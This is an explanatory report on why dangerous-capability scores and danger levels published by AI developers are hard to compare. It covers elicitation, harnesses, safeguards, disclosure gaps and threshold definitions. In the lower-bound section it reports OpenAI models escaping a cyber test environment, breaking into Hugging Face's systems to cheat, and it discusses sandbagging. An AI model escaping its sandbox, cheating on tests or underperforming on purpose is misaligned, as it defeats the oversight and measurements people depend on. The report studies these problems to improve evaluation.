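# Comparability of Dangerous-Capability Estimates Reported by AI Developers

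## What developers estimate and what a fair comparison requires

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests on their own models and publish the results in model reports, which some of them call system cards or model cards. The tests mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which worries evaluators because it could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Government institutes and independent evaluators test some of the same models. Readers can use the numbers in two model reports to judge which model is more dangerous only if they also know how each company produced its numbers.

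*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines added risk as what a particular person or group can accomplish with a model that they could not accomplish with the tools they already had. By this measure, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. A very good explanation of uranium enrichment adds less risk when the user has no centrifuges than when the user is a state that owns them.

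### From a task to a published conclusion

In a typical biology test, the model answers questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and evaluators compare its answers with those of medical professionals. Cybersecurity tests are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness that evaluators planted in a computer system to recover a hidden piece of text. For AI research, evaluators set engineering problems, such as writing a more efficient algorithm, and score the model against solutions by human experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives examples of all three in its survey of practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

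*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lays out each step of a cyber test. AISI first chose the skills to test, such as reverse engineering and attacks on web applications. It then assigned each task a human completion time, timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempted the tasks with simple supporting software and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or a fragment of one). AISI used the success rates to calculate the length of task, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, this length was 16 minutes. AISI's full wording limits the estimate to this setup, this number of tokens and similar tasks.

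Unlike AISI, a developer must also decide whether a new model has reached a capability threshold in its safety policy, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one such policy. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the then-unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's highest cyber level, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold. The framework defines that threshold in words, roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so someone has to judge whether a set of test scores meets it. A published conclusion therefore contains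 both a measurement and a judgement, and two developers can differ in either.

### Who runs the test

The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. In the simplest arrangement, a developer writes or picks the tasks, runs them on its own model and publishes the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three models in that family reaches the company's threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a self-reported estimate, meaning a capability result or danger level that a developer publishes about its own model from tests it ran itself.

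A developer can also run a test written by someone else. The Frontier Model Forum lists several public task sets that its members commonly used in 2025, including LAB-Bench for practical biology research and SWE-bench for software repair. Firms that use the same task set give their models the same questions, but each firm still decides how to present them, so the result remains a self-reported estimate. In a common test, an outside body chooses the task set or scenario and applies it to models from several developers.

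An independent estimate is one produced by a body other than the developer, such as AISI's results from testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own cyber tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), such work is valuable because assessors choose their own tests, and so can show whether a safety conclusion holds up under an approach the developer did not design. However, outsiders often have less time with the model and know less about it.

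Finally, an outside body can review the developer's evidence without testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that include this kind of review, with deep and secure access to companies' unpublished information. The reviewer can judge whether a firm's tests support its conclusion but doesn't produce a new score, and two firms whose evidence passes may still have tested in quite different ways. Independence makes an estimate more credible, but it makes two estimates comparable only if the same outside body, or several using the same method, tested both models.

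### What goes into a score

A fair comparison first requires knowing which version of a model the evaluators tested and which provider hosted it. After AISI reported on one checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, it received a later one, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because some store its numbers at lower precision.

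Safeguards also affect the score. A model that refuses a question about pathogens gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore often run pre-mitigation tests, which remove the safeguards that block harmful requests, and sometimes keep a low-refusal version of the model for this. Post-mitigation tests leave the safeguards in place. The pre-mitigation score indicates what someone could do after getting around the safeguards, while the post-mitigation score indicates what a user can do when the safeguards work. If one model has a low post-mitigation score and another has a high pre-mitigation score, the safeguards alone may explain the difference.

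Estimates also depend on elicitation, the work done to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for the kind of task at hand) and repeated attempts. Much of this work goes into the harness, which many papers call a scaffold: the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a study of the public SWE-bench ranking, concludes that each score there reflects a model and a harness together, not the model alone. The budget, meaning the tokens, time or money a model may spend on a task, affects scores too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes ability as a curve that tends to climb as the budget grows, so a single published score is one point on the curve.

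Extra budget can also buy extra attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. Nothing about the model has changed between the 10% and the 65%.

Whether one model ranks above another can depend on the scoring rule. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the later Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The two models tie if a single success counts as solving the exercise, but Mythos Preview scores twice as high if the score is the average over all attempts.

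The choice of tasks can make estimates hard to compare, even when the measure seems universal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common capability limit and measure it partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI published its own figures, computed on a fixed sample of its internal code. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that these figures cannot be compared directly with those of models tested on other data.

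Scores can differ by chance even when everything else matches. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, in a complete rerun with the same harness and the same 15 tasks. A two-task lead on a set that small is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Put together, the gap between two firms' published scores has three parts:

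gap in scores = difference between the models + effect of different test conditions + chance

The gap between two models' scores can stand in for the difference in their capabilities if it is large relative to chance variation and the test conditions either match or differ in a way whose effect is known and can be subtracted. That effect is hard to subtract. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, found that the effect of a harness varies from model to model and can reverse between easier and harder tasks. Measuring a harness's effect on one company's model therefore does not show what its effect would be on another's. The paper calls a comparison of two models under two different harnesses "close to uninterpretable as a model comparison".

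### Ranking, thresholds and trends

How much these factors matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ranking firms is the most demanding use, because small differences decide the order and every factor above can produce one. In the 15-task experiment, GPT-4o tied with one Anthropic model in one harness, tied with another in a second harness, and came last in a third. A ranking requires matched versions, safeguards, tasks and scoring; enough repeated runs to distinguish a real lead from chance; and some evidence that the order stays the same when the harness changes.

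Checking whether a model has reached a threshold requires less agreement between firms but more rigour within each. If a model reaches the threshold despite a poor harness and a small budget, the conclusion stands, because better conditions would be unlikely to have made it less able. If it falls short under those conditions, the result is inconclusive. How much this matters depends largely on the model's distance from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even a significant measurement error does no harm far below a threshold, but a small improvement close to it may be meaningful. Firms need to use the same test only if someone wants to treat "below the threshold" in two reports as the same finding, which also requires the two thresholds to mean the same thing.

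One common exception is when a developer argues that its new model is acceptable because it scores below an older one already on the market without special safeguards. Because this safety conclusion rests on a comparison, the developer needs to test both models under consistent conditions.

Consistency over time matters most for following a trend. If a test understates every model by the same proportion, the growth rate is correct even though every value is too low. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, while stating that the limit understates what the models can do. But the proportion has to stay constant. AISI later found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the fixed limit had also understated the growth rate. The trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

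### Why a test gives a lower bound

Breaking into a test system shows that a model can do so, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt, with different tools or a larger budget. The test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned this into a mathematical model. It dates from before the current systems, but its logic does not depend on any of them. They place danger on a single scale and let y stand for a model's true level. Tests for levels above y always fail; tests at or below y succeed with some reliability, which the function r, the test sensitivity, describes. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detected. The probability that this estimate is no higher than some level x is

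F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

Suppose the sensitivity is the same number r everywhere and y lies well above the bottom of the scale. The estimate then falls short of the truth by 1/r on average. If two developers have equally dangerous models, but one tests thoroughly (r = 2) and the other sparsely (r = 0.5), the first estimate will be too low by half a unit on average and the second by two units, so the developer that tested less appears to have the safer model. Less testing also makes a developer less likely to notice that a model has passed a threshold. When the model is one unit past it, the probability of noticing is 1 − exp(−r), or 86% for the thorough developer and 39% for the other.

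The model assumes that no test overstates danger, and events since 2024 have cast doubt on that assumption. An AI model that has seen the questions in training, or that finds the answers during the test, can score above its real ability. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to search their records of test runs for cheating, and warns that models that are better at solving problems may find new ways to cheat. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained with such help overstates the skill the tasks were meant to measure, even if the break-in itself took considerable hacking skill. The lower bound holds only for successes achieved without cheating or prior exposure to the questions, and only for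 the tasks in the test. For example, a model that succeeds against an undefended network may fail against a defended one.

Developers, however, mostly want an upper bound, because a firm that reports a model as below a threshold is claiming that the model cannot do something. OpenAI concedes in its framework that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the point of the exercise is to bound capabilities from above. The objection is fair, but a developer can partly meet it by trying hard to elicit the ability, showing that the score has stopped rising with more budget, and leaving a margin for better techniques that outsiders may find later.

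None of this helps against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test by its own choice or because someone instructed it to. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability. Anyone who concludes from test behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that it was not sandbagging.

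### The same conditions or the best conditions

An evaluator testing several models can use identical conditions for all of them (fixed-protocol testing) or the conditions that suit each one best (best-effort testing). The International Network sensibly holds that grading should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings need to be the same only if the evaluator's question requires it. Testing a model with a prompt that works badly on it gives little evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

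The case for a fixed protocol is mostly practical. Other people can repeat the test, it costs less, and the evaluator has little room to favour one model. It also removes a known source of variation when comparing scores. But identical conditions can still favour one model over another. *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ran two models in a common harness and in their vendors' own harnesses. Kimi-K2.6 went from 3.7% in the common harness to 16.7% in its vendor's, and Qwen3.7-Max went from 0.0% to 13.3%. The paper notes that two models are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a reader who saw only the common-harness results would have concluded that Qwen3.7-Max could not do these tasks at all.

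The argument for best-effort testing is that an attacker doesn't have to use a standard harness. OpenAI's framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, calls for tests with the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) goes further and proposes letting a human step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, because the aim is to learn what is possible under favourable conditions.

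The quality of best-effort elicitation varies between evaluators. A developer knows its own model and has months to work on it, while an outside body may have neither advantage. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that often transfer poorly from one model to another. When two best-effort scores differ, some of the difference may be due to who did the elicitation. Evaluators can also overestimate a capability if they keep adjusting prompts on the questions whose results they will report. The International Network addresses this by tuning on one part of the task set and keeping another part, typically 20–30%, untouched until the final run.

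Best effort is the better choice for testing against a threshold, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than making an untidy comparison. A trend is hard to measure without a fixed protocol. A ranking needs something of both, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how far the conclusions change. AISI now tests at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. For each test, it is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks. Once two models have both levelled off, an evaluator can compare them fairly on that test and in that harness, even if one needed far more tokens. If either was still improving when the tokens ran out, part of the gap between them may be due to the budget.

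## What developers' published reports disclose

To compare two firms' scores, a reader has to find the test conditions in the firms' model reports, and some firms publish very little. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the documents that seven developers had issued with their leading models and rated how much detail each developer gave on dangerous-capability tests.

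| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Pages on these and similar risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | High | High | High | 36 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | 16 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High | High | 8 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal, no figures | Minimal, no figures | None | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1, xAI Grok 3, Zhipu AI GLM-4 | None | None | None | None |

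The page counts are a rough guide at best, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports each covered two models and Google DeepMind had described some of its tests at length in separate papers. The bigger difference is that three firms published scores and the other four didn't. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but gave no results.

The models in the table are now old, but reports on newer models still differ in style in the same way. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150-page report on that model with Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests, and complained that both firms mentioned tests without giving the results.

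Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and that only nine (1.1%) had results published by launch. SemiAnalysis counted any concrete result on harmful output, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) or dangerous capabilities, so fewer models may have dangerous-capability results. It found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

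Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the count behind the 3.6% figure includes 116 research models as well as 741 product models, and that a result for a flagship model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly and then released ten smaller variants would score 1 in 11. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US firms, some of which might also score poorly. It warned against ranking the Chinese firms by their shares, because the firms name versions and sizes differently. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) points out that firms may also have tested privately.

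Outsiders cannot compare their results with those a developer keeps private. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how easily attackers could hijack GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, when it worked as an agent. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no agent-security results, which left no developer figures to compare with CAISI's.

### The STREAM standard

For developers that do publish, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist of what a report should contain about each test. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in chemistry and biology, and its 28 items fall into six categories:

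- Threat relevance: the threat that the test bears on, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- Test construction: the number of questions, their format, the scoring method, the origin and quality control of the grading criteria, and details of the human or AI graders.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques for drawing out the model's ability.
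- Performance: average or best scores, margins of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baselines: how people did on the test, who they were, and how their test differed from the model's. If there are no human results, the report should explain why and offer some other point of comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, the results that would have overturned it, a forecast of near-term performance, the time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

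Normally no more than 23 of the 28 items apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders. A report earns partial credit on an item for giving the minimum information and full credit for a complete account. A developer can withhold details that would help an attacker and still earn credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

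STREAM rates only reporting, so a poor test described in full scores higher than a good test described in little detail. A perfect score also doesn't make two firms' results comparable, because the firms may have tested under different conditions. But full descriptions would show readers those differences, so they could interpret the gap between the results cautiously. The items on format, elicitation and uncertainty matter most for this purpose, and a forecast of future performance hardly matters.

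### Three reports against the checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which were published before STREAM. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently graded each applicable item and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one researcher did the first pass on the Gemini report. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

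The grades varied even within a single report. OpenAI's reporting on o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's highest grade for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These fractions are a poor basis for ranking the firms, because each item counts the same, whether it concerns the model version or a forecast, and the researchers accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

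Together, the three firms satisfied more items than any one of them did alone. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one report partly satisfied the item, and for eight, at least one fully satisfied it. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had been able to publish. A developer could have copied some of it, such as the number of questions or the scores of human experts, from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

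No report satisfied the other seven items, which included a sample question and a full description of elicitation. The lack of a full elicitation description hinders comparison most, because undisclosed prompts, tools and budgets can shift scores considerably. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold these details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. In such cases, they recommend that an independent party check the elicitation and vouch for it publicly. This would make a score more credible, but would not by itself make it comparable with another firm's.

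The study covers one season's reports in one field, and Reed and colleagues chose firms that were already among the most open. The researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed.

### The same benchmark in different versions

All three reports included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse, so none of the reports had everything needed to judge whether a difference was real and how much it mattered.

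The format also varied. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio's recommended version, published after the o3 report, is much harder because it requires the model to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the scores from the easier version would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. Reed and colleagues suspect that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. Comparing o3's 59% with a 44% from another firm's model on the harder version would be a worse mistake, because the format alone could produce that 15-point gap, as it did for o3.

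OpenAI handled a similar change to ProtocolQA well. It explained that it had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic, and a developer can include an explanation like that with almost no effort.

Google DeepMind also gave no human baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how the model compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the researchers note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors the model.

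A single developer's version of a test can also change over time. Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic used 39 of them for Claude 4, according to the Future of Life Institute, and 35 for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, when technical constraints ruled out the rest. OpenAI (2026) recorded in the changelog of its GPT-6 Astra system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which concern a model's behaviour more than its abilities, after first publishing the card. It reported the results from the new versions in an appendix. Disclosing the change is good practice, but anyone who cites such a score now has to specify which version of the test it came from.

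### A wider record of benchmark scores

Three reports are a small sample. For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built software that gathers published results automatically. By June 2026 it had collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The benchmarks are of every kind, from school mathematics to software engineering, so the findings apply to dangerous-capability tests only by analogy.

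The software first matches results for the same model, which one source may list as "gpt-4" and another as "gpt-4-0613". It then files each score by benchmark, part of the benchmark and scoring rule. Where two or more reports cover the same model, benchmark and scoring rule, it calculates a comparability signal, which flags scores that differ by more than 5% and lists the settings that differ between the reports.

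Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, so most results could not be compared. Among the roughly 900 pairings with more than one reporting party, the software flagged 7.2% because their scores differed by more than 5%. Of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported results under the same scoring rule, it flagged 94, or 51.9%. The second figure is more relevant to comparing firms, because it covers scores that seem like they should match. It still overstates the effect of test conditions somewhat, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. On a small test, two identical procedures could easily produce scores that differ by more than 5%.

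The settings that might explain such differences are mostly missing. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few basic details needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the token limit. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, the records never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In 180 pairings where both the developer and an outsider reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers supplied none.

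The method may partly explain that last contrast. The software collects results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers' submissions, so it could miss a token limit given in the appendix of a long model report. Ghosh and colleagues instead attribute the gaps to public reporting itself and expect any platform that draws on the same sources to find them. Even if developers report the conditions elsewhere, a person who sees a score on a leaderboard will rarely find them next to it.

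Developers were the only source for 15.1% of agentic results but 0.8% of safety benchmark results. Tests of cyber skill and AI research are largely agentic, so the tests closest to dangerous capabilities may be among those most likely to lack outside results.

### Scores with and without safeguards

A developer can describe its questions, harness and budget fully and still mislead if it reports a model only with its safeguards or only without them. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model would answer a share c of dangerous questions correctly if it never refused, and that it refuses a share r of them whether or not it knows the answer. Its post-mitigation score is then

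score = c × (1 − r)

A report that gives only the post-mitigation score can make two very different models look equally harmless. A model that could answer 80% of the questions but refuses three-quarters of them scores 20%, and so does a model that could answer only 25% and refuses a fifth. Someone who defeats the safeguards gets more than three times as many correct answers from the first model. Reporting only the pre-mitigation score can hide just as much. If two models both score 80% before mitigation, but one then refuses 95% of requests and the other refuses 10%, an ordinary user will get correct answers to 4% of the questions from one and 72% from the other.

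In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues illustrated the point with four models that developers have since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' underlying knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure the safeguards, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and used another AI model to judge whether each reply complied.

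OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the chemistry test, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while the other three models complied with 10–15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would put o1 and GPT-4o in the same class, and one who saw only the compliance rates would think o1 was as safe as the two weaker models, despite its considerably higher chemistry score. The researchers concluded that if 60% on the chemistry test is too high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while OpenAI's priority for o1 should have been to stop people from stealing it or getting around its refusals.

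The result is adequate as an illustration. On 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% compliance is two replies, so the order of the three models with the lowest rates means little, but GPT-4o's 50% is well above theirs. Multiple-choice chemistry is also a weak measure of the ability to make a weapon, and the researchers did not present their figures as definitive safety assessments.

Their survey of practice at the time found that firms differed in which model versions they reported on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without them. Meta did not specify which version it had tested. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version and published no results with safeguards. It also did not state that version's refusal rate. By the formula above, testing a version that still refuses one question in ten will understate the model's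 ability by a tenth.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a firm should know both whether its unprotected model has a dangerous skill and whether its safeguards hold, because safeguards can fail and later models will be more capable. They are answering the objection that one result is enough, since the strength of the safeguards makes no difference to the present risk if the model lacks the skill, and the skill does no harm if the safeguards hold. Both results also help when comparing firms, because one developer may call its model safe for lacking an ability and another for refusing to use one, and those findings measure different things.

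### From results to a safety conclusion

Critics have argued since at least 2024 that even the more detailed reports do not support the conclusions developers draw from them, and they found more examples in reports from spring 2025. OpenAI wrote that o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but still below its threshold. Yet o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four tests in that part of the report, and OpenAI described the fourth as nearing saturation. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model below the threshold or what results would have put it above. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet get users consistently through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but the figures it published came from six multiple-choice tests without human scores. Anthropic attached a threshold to many of its individual tests but mostly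 did not explain how much each one counted towards its finding that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need stronger safeguards.

Reed and colleagues found the same gap when they applied their checklist. None of the three firms had said concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. They gave Anthropic some credit for its thresholds and noted that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally.

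These benchmarks are better at ruling danger out than at establishing it, so the results don't prove that the models were dangerous. A model that does much worse than experts on questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through that work. One that does better than experts may or may not be able to, because answering questions is different from helping a person succeed in the lab. Once a model outscores experts on every test, the benchmarks cannot support a finding of safety, and the developer needs other evidence, such as trials with people. Critics complained that developers kept citing the benchmarks as support after that point without explaining what else the finding rested on. This criticism seems right for biology in the o3 report but is weaker for cyber at Google DeepMind, where scores were low enough to suggest the company's conclusion even without a stated threshold.

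Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may have good reasons to weigh its evidence as a whole, and that rules are hard to set in advance while the science of evaluation is young. They still want firms to publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher level of risk. A firm could revise this set later if it gave reasons.

Public replies to this kind of criticism have been short. When FLI graded eight companies in December 2025 and gave none more than a C+, Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies", and the other six did not immediately respond. FLI's grades covered much more than test reports, and neither company's reply addressed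 how a set of scores supports a conclusion.

When a developer reports that a model is below a capability threshold without explaining why, readers have to take the result on trust. This criticism carries less weight where a developer now reports that a model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber skills in September 2026. It still applies to any risk that a developer claims to have ruled out.

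### Two cyber tests that both firms reported in 2026

At the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released new models and reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws. In the summary of its system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations" in the card, these two included. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, opens with a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives the same figure, along with 42.4% on ExploitGym. These headline claims come with the following details:

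| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Better than Claude Opus 5, no figure | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Better than Claude Opus 5, no figure | 42.4% |
| Point of comparison | The firm's own earlier model | The firm's own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards during the test | Not given | Not given, presumably off |
| Harness | Not given | Not given |
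| Token budget and number of attempts | Not given | Not given |

The entry "presumably off" is an inference from Android Central's report that OpenAI blocks exploit creation in the released version of Astra. A model that refused to write exploits would be very unlikely to get a full score for writing them.

The two models cannot be compared from these claims. Anthropic's claim only ranks its own models, so it gives no figure to compare with OpenAI's. Even with a percentage for Mythos 5.1, a comparison would require the test conditions missing from the table.

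ExploitBench is also a weak basis for comparison because Astra has already scored 100%. If Mythos 5.1 matched that score, readers could not tell which model is more capable, and if it scored 95%, the gap could reflect a smaller token budget as easily as a weaker model. ExploitGym would be more informative because Astra still fails more than half of it. For now, readers can conclude that each firm's new model outperforms one of its older models, provided the firm tested both in the same way.

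## What the danger levels declared by different developers mean

Developers often publish a danger level for a model as well as its scores, and the levels look easier to compare than the scores. OpenAI rates models High or Critical in biology and chemistry, in cyber, and in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's model reports), and another for automated research. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", and Meta has moderate, high and critical risk thresholds.

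Developers define each level in a sentence or two, so comparing levels mostly means reading the definitions closely. The biology wording below comes from Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI still used that framework's cyber definition for Astra in September 2026. The wording for Google DeepMind and Meta comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison published in December 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Either developer may have changed its wording since then.

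| Level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated in the definition |
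| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop and deploy new weapons on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without a world-leading specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
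| Meta, outcome 1 | Actors with low or moderate skill | Produce known medium-impact weapons | What only the AI makes possible |

Meta has two further outcomes for highly skilled groups, one for high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents and one for novel ones.

The four firms use four different baselines. Google DeepMind also differs in measuring expected harm, which depends on how many people might attempt an attack as well as on how much the model helps each of them. A model that helps many people slightly could reach Google DeepMind's level without giving any single novice the "meaningful" help that OpenAI's High requires. Microsoft, whose policy METR also quotes, includes in its own High level both helping an expert with a novel weapon and helping someone with a science education make a known one. Readers could not tell from the label alone which of the two a Microsoft model could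 do.

### OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1

These two levels are similar. Both concern people with basic technical training and weapons that already exist, and both call for stronger safeguards against misuse and theft.

Still, a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon but not through using it would reach OpenAI's High level, which covers creating a threat, but not CB-1, which covers deployment as well. CB-1 also requires a serious potential for catastrophic damage. The definition of High has no such condition, but this difference is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's framework as a whole concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

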